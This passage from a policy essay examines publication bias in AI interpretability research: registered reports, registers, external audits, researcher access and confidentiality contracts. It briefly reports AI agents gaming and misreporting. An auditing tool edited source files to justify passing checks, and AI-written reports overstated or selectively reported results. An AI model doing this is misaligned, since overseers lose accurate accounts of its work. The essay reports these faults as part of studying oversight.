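The protections in Meta's election project covered the results but not the choice of experiments. Most remedies proposed for interpretability also address only part of the problem. For example, a remedy that stops a company from hiding a failed study may not help outsiders carry out studies they currently can't.

### Registered reports

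A journal that accepts a registered report promises to publish it whatever the researchers find, so the journal can't select papers by their results. This should also encourage researchers to write up their failures, since they no longer have to fear rejection.

The best-known evidence comes from psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each paper they examined. In a random sample of 152 standard papers, the results supported that hypothesis 96% of the time. In the 71 registered reports published by November 2018, they did so 44% of the time. Comparing the odds gives:

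(0.96 / 0.04) / (0.44 / 0.56) ≈ 31

If both groups had tested equally promising hypotheses and differed only in which results were published, a positive result in the standard literature would have been about 31 times as likely to appear as a negative one.

Probably neither condition holds. A researcher who doubts that an effect exists has a good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication, so registered reports may test less likely hypotheses. The format also discourages researchers from trying one analysis after another until one gives a positive result. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly contribute to the gap, but their comparison can't separate these from a difference in hypotheses.

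AI researchers have little experience with preregistration. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops for preregistered studies in 2020 and 2021. *Reproducibility* reports that such initiatives drew few submissions compared with the main conferences, and that no AI venue required preregistration in 2025. The same paper cites a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration overall, although it can add stress and lengthen projects.

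A registered report about a closed model would have a further weakness, because the journal's promise to publish doesn't bind the company. If the company reviews the paper after the results are in, it can still withhold it, unless it gave up that right when the journal accepted the plan. Even then, as critics of Meta's partnerships pointed out, the journal can't tell whether the company has already run the experiment privately.

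The format suits a test whose design is settled and whose outcome matters to other people. Anthropic could, for example, commit in advance to running the CHIVE comparison on Claude and publishing the result, whatever it is.

### Registers and the missing count

Even a bare list of registered studies, with no results, lets readers put limits on a company's true success rate, which they can't do from published papers alone. Suppose a company registers 100 interpretability studies and publishes 30, of which 24 report success. The success rate in its papers is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 24%, if all 70 unpublished studies failed, to 94%, if they all succeeded. If the company had published 90 studies, 72 of them successful, the range would narrow to between 72% and 82%.

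A register that also required a line or two about each outcome would give the exact rate. Reporting of drug trials became less selective after registration rules took effect, though other pressures on companies were also changing.

Registries can also reveal what published papers leave out. *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments* compared papers with the designs and questionnaires in a study registry and found that about 40% of studies did not fully report their experimental conditions and about 70% did not report all their outcome measures. Reported effects were about twice as large as unreported ones. In interpretability, the equivalent omissions would be layers, datasets and quality measures that a team tried but did not report.

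Registration is poorly suited to fast exploratory work. An interpretability researcher may notice an odd component, guess what it does and find out within an hour that the guess was wrong. Registering the guess could take longer than testing it. Registering only the guesses that survive a quick look would reintroduce the selection that registration is meant to prevent.

Lee argues for publishing more failed experiments but warns that a flood of careless reports could be worse than the current lack of them. He distinguishes between sound experiments that find nothing, experiments with a faulty method, and cases where nobody can tell which it was. Failed probes will often belong to the third group, because it can be unclear whether the model lacks the concept or the researcher picked the wrong layer. Lee leaves open how to deal with the extra labour, intellectual property and competitive risk.

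A workable register would probably cover only tests meant to support a public claim, such as a comparison between a new method and a baseline. Software could keep a rough count of exploratory analyses. A system card could then report how many transcripts a tool flagged, how many of those the investigators followed up and how many they dropped.

Companies might object that a register tells competitors what they are working on. Sealed entries, like the sealed plans in Meta's project, would help, but someone would still have to check for unregistered studies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that auditors sample company logs at random and track the company's use of computing power. Tracking computing power works better for large training runs than for interpretability, because a linear probe uses so little that it would be hard to detect.

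### A study that published all 141 results

Researchers can publish everything they tried in a project, so that the results don't determine what gets reported. Kendiukhov (2026) did so in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, a study of scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. These models represent each gene internally as a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Kendiukhov examined whether the arrangement of the points reflects real biology, for instance whether genes that regulate one another lie close together.

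An AI system did the experimental work. One part read the earlier results and proposed hypotheses, and another wrote and ran the code. Over 52 rounds it tested 141 hypotheses against null controls, versions of the data with some of the real structure scrambled. A pattern that is just as strong in the scrambled data doesn't show what the researcher hoped. The mildest control shuffled the numbers that represent the genes. Others kept more of the structure intact, such as how many near neighbours each gene had. The strictest check required a result to beat every type of control.

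| Stage | Hypotheses left | Share of the 141 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 141 | 100% |
| At least pointed the right way | About 40 | 28% |
| Passed the main control | About 27 | 19% |
| Passed the strictest check | Fewer than 15 | About 10% |

About 70 of the others clearly failed and 30 were inconclusive. A paper that reported only the 27 could have described each test accurately, yet roughly half of its findings would have failed the strictest check. Readers also need to know that 141 hypotheses were tested to judge the 27, because if all 141 were false and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about seven would still have appeared to succeed.

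Large effects were no more reliable than small ones, so an author who picked the most impressive numbers for a paper would have picked some of the least reliable. One measure of curvature seemed to help identify regulatory pairs in all 24 tests, but it failed its control in all six groups. In another series, the AI system kept adding biological information to its best result. The improvement in the area under the curve grew from 0.094 to 0.134, while the share of groups that passed fell from all to none.

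The 10% isn't a success rate for interpretability in general. Many of the later hypotheses built on earlier successes, so they weren't independent, and gaps in the gene databases may have made some real patterns look like failures. The study shows that full reporting is feasible when software runs the experiments and keeps the records. It doesn't show that a company would agree to it, because Kendiukhov, at the University of Tübingen, had no product to protect.

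### Re-running published work automatically

Publishing everything doesn't help much if the results are wrong. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI tool that reads an interpretability project's report and code, reruns the code, and checks whether the findings extend to a new model or new data. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Three human experts independently went through the same checklists, one expert per project.

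The experts found 87 problems. The tool caught 67 of them and raised 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checklist items, while versions that couldn't run the code agreed on about 45%. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average. The tool usually needed less than half an hour for AI-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

Some of the problems were a form of selective reporting. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the tool got 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Another AI agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a hypothesis even though its key measure was −4.2%. A human-written project lacked the code for its probe experiments.

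More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but the checks covered faults as minor as repetitive code, and AI agents had produced two-thirds of the projects. The experts were also among the study's authors. The tool failed an item if any of its three runs did, so it was bound to flag more than a single run would have. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. This is a serious fault in an auditor, but stricter instructions nearly eliminated it.

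Re-running experiments can't uncover a study that nobody published, but it can make the loss matter less, because other people can produce the missing results themselves when experiments are cheap. Kantamneni and colleagues did something like this when they tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets. For claims about Claude's activations, Anthropic would have to run the tool itself or give an outsider access.

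### What a better contract would contain

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's agreements with outside testers. One extract requires testers to get written approval before they publish research. It also treats the outputs of unreleased models, and anything testers discover by using those models, as confidential. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential. A third ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, which have no time limit. According to OpenAI, its reviews check for confidential material and factual errors, and payment never depends on the results.

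Two years is a long time when companies replace their models within months. A better contract might give the company, say, 60 days to object or fix a security flaw, after which the researchers could publish even without its consent. The company could then delay publication but not block it, which would directly address the selection of papers by their results. It is unclear from the drug-trial studies how much difference this would make.

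Limiting review to confidential material is harder in interpretability than in tests of behaviour, since a company could call every activation confidential, so the contract would need to list the secrets in advance. For instance, the number of values in each activation list reveals the width of the model's layers, which a company may reasonably want to hide. Researchers could leave it out and still report how accurate their probe was, how the baseline performed, and whether the layer was early or late in the network. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes and want the final record to include the company's objections and the auditors' answers where appropriate.

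Disclosure is the easiest of these terms to adopt. Each paper would state who could have blocked or edited it and whether they did, much as METR's notes on its own contracts do. This can't restore a blocked result, but it lets readers decide how much weight to give the company's silence. A clause that keeps the contract secret makes such disclosure harder. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, already requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for the most accommodating auditor.

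Their lead author, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, gave limits on publishing as a reason for leaving OpenAI. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business or influence if companies adopted the plan. That is a reason to look harder at how much auditing the plan calls for, but it doesn't count against the contract terms, most of which have precedents in other industries.

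### Legal protection for researchers and staff

Some outsiders study commercial models as ordinary customers. A company that dislikes their work could close their accounts or threaten to sue. A "safe harbour" is a promise, in law or in the company's terms, not to punish research done in good faith. Brundage and colleagues recommend limiting safe harbours to people who follow established practices, because a blanket promise could leave nobody liable for damage from reckless testing. A safe harbour would protect someone who edits prompts to find out why Claude behaved oddly, but it wouldn't give them access to the model's activations.

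Employees need a different kind of protection. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect whistleblowers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This helps an employee who reports a hidden danger, but it may be much less useful to one who reveals that the company never published a disappointing study of sparse autoencoders, because withholding a null result is usually neither illegal nor dangerous.

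Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels, and even rewards, for staff who report that a company has withheld information from its auditors. A modest version, which let staff tell an auditor that a study exists without describing what it found, could help with the missing count. The auditor could then ask the company for the study. The rule would have to be very clear, because after OpenAI's dismissals in October, few employees are likely to rely on an informal understanding of what they may tell an outsider.

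### Levels of access

Freedom to publish is of little use to researchers who can't run the experiment. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access. They wrote them for tests of dangerous abilities, but the levels also show what an interpretability researcher could and couldn't do:

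| Level | Access to the model | Possible interpretability work |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "black-box" | Answers and written reasoning, including from earlier versions and versions without safety training | Editing prompts to see what changes the answer |
| 2, "grey-box" | Also the probabilities of output words, and further training on the researcher's own data | Measuring shifts too small to change the answer |
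| 3, "white-box" | Also full access to activations, to read and to change | Training probes and testing whether a component causes a behaviour |

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 access today. Unfortunately for interpretability, their level 2 leaves out activations, although their broader definition of grey-box access includes a limited view of activations. They call level 3 experimental, and in January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. In November 2026, Goodfire made an agreement with OpenAI to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which goes beyond what Charnock and colleagues found.

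Time matters as well. By their reading, the European code treats 20 business days as adequate for most outside evaluations, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is long enough to run existing tests, but not to train a sparse autoencoder, discover that it was a poor choice and try something else.

There is some evidence that deeper access helps researchers find problems. Charnock and colleagues report that, on open-weight models, methods that use a model's internals have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. It also reports that a similar exercise at OpenAI in October 2026 found some. However, CHIVE's reading tools added nothing to a careful reading of the transcript. White-box access makes more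 experiments possible, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be informative.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for audits of whole companies, based on how confident the auditor can be:

| Audit level | Typical length | What the auditor does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests one system and mostly trusts what the company reports | $300,000 to $600,000 |
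| 2 | Months | Repeats a sample of the company's own tests and interviews staff | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Has white-box access to all models and does extensive interpretability research | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Looks for deliberate deception, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

They consider the top two levels out of reach for now, and describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. For the question of which results get published, level 2 may be the most useful, because repeating a sample of internal tests can expose cherry-picking. The same idea would work for interpretability studies. If an auditor drew 30 internal studies at random and the true success rate was 20%, the estimate would usually land within about 14 percentage points:

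1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.14

That would be enough to show that a published record with 70% successes was misleading, and the auditor wouldn't have to reveal what any of the studies were about. But the auditor would need a complete list of studies to draw from, so a register would still be needed.

### Clean rooms and the fear of theft

Companies worry, with reason, that outsiders with deep access will leak or steal the model. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's design, and that activations and gradients (the signals that guide training) could help an attacker reconstruct some of its parameters. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. At least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

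Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The same month, OpenAI said it would review its approach to third-party testing, including how it isolates risky tests and handles requests for weaker safeguards.

The usual answer is to keep the parameters on the company's servers and have the researcher either send in code or work on site at a monitored computer. Brundage and colleagues borrow two arrangements from company mergers. A "clean room" is an isolated place, physical or digital, for examining secrets. A "clean team" is a group of people who may see the secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Companies can add temporary accounts, background checks and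 logs of everything a visitor opens.

In an interpretability study, the researcher might train a probe inside the clean room and leave with its accuracy scores but not the probe itself, because its length would reveal the width of the layer. Someone has to inspect what leaves the room. If company staff do it, they see every finding before publication and can object, so an outside reviewer bound to secrecy would be a better choice.

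These arrangements take staff time, and companies may not have people with the right experience. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard procedures to reduce the burden, and accept that longer evaluations could delay a model's release.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also have secrets to protect. A company that sees the test questions could train its next model to pass them. In August 2026, a team led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, which develops privacy software, reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite designed to keep each side's secrets from the other, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Earlier trials of OpenMined's software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only small models that weren't in commercial use. Flash-Lite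 is a commercial product, but Google introduced it as the cheapest and fastest model in its family, and the technology isn't yet efficient enough for very large models.

Deeper access can also make publishing harder, because a company can call more of the findings confidential. Researchers would do better to negotiate access and publication rights together.

### Sharing among companies

Some findings are too dangerous to publish but would be useful to other AI companies. If one company discovers an easy way to defeat a probe that detects misuse, it could warn its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, without telling attackers.

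Private sharing could leave the public worse informed, however, even if no company becomes more secretive. Suppose four companies would each discover that a popular interpretability method fails, and each has a 30% chance of publishing the failure. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

Now suppose the company that finds the failure first tells the other three, and they skip the experiment. This saves them time, but the chance that the public hears about the failure drops to 30%. The numbers are invented, and in practice companies influence one another's decisions. The Forum could reduce this problem by publishing a yearly count of the results its members exchange, with a general description of each and a reason for keeping the details private. Members might accept that more readily than publishing the full results.

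Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, and that the Forum bring its founding members together to start it. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, a practice that has repeatedly caused trouble elsewhere. A pooled fund would make an assessor less dependent on any one company, though still dependent on the industry. Its effect would depend heavily on who chose the projects. If outsiders could use the money for questions that no company had asked, the fund would also help with selection in which questions get studied, which a register or a right to publish can't fix.
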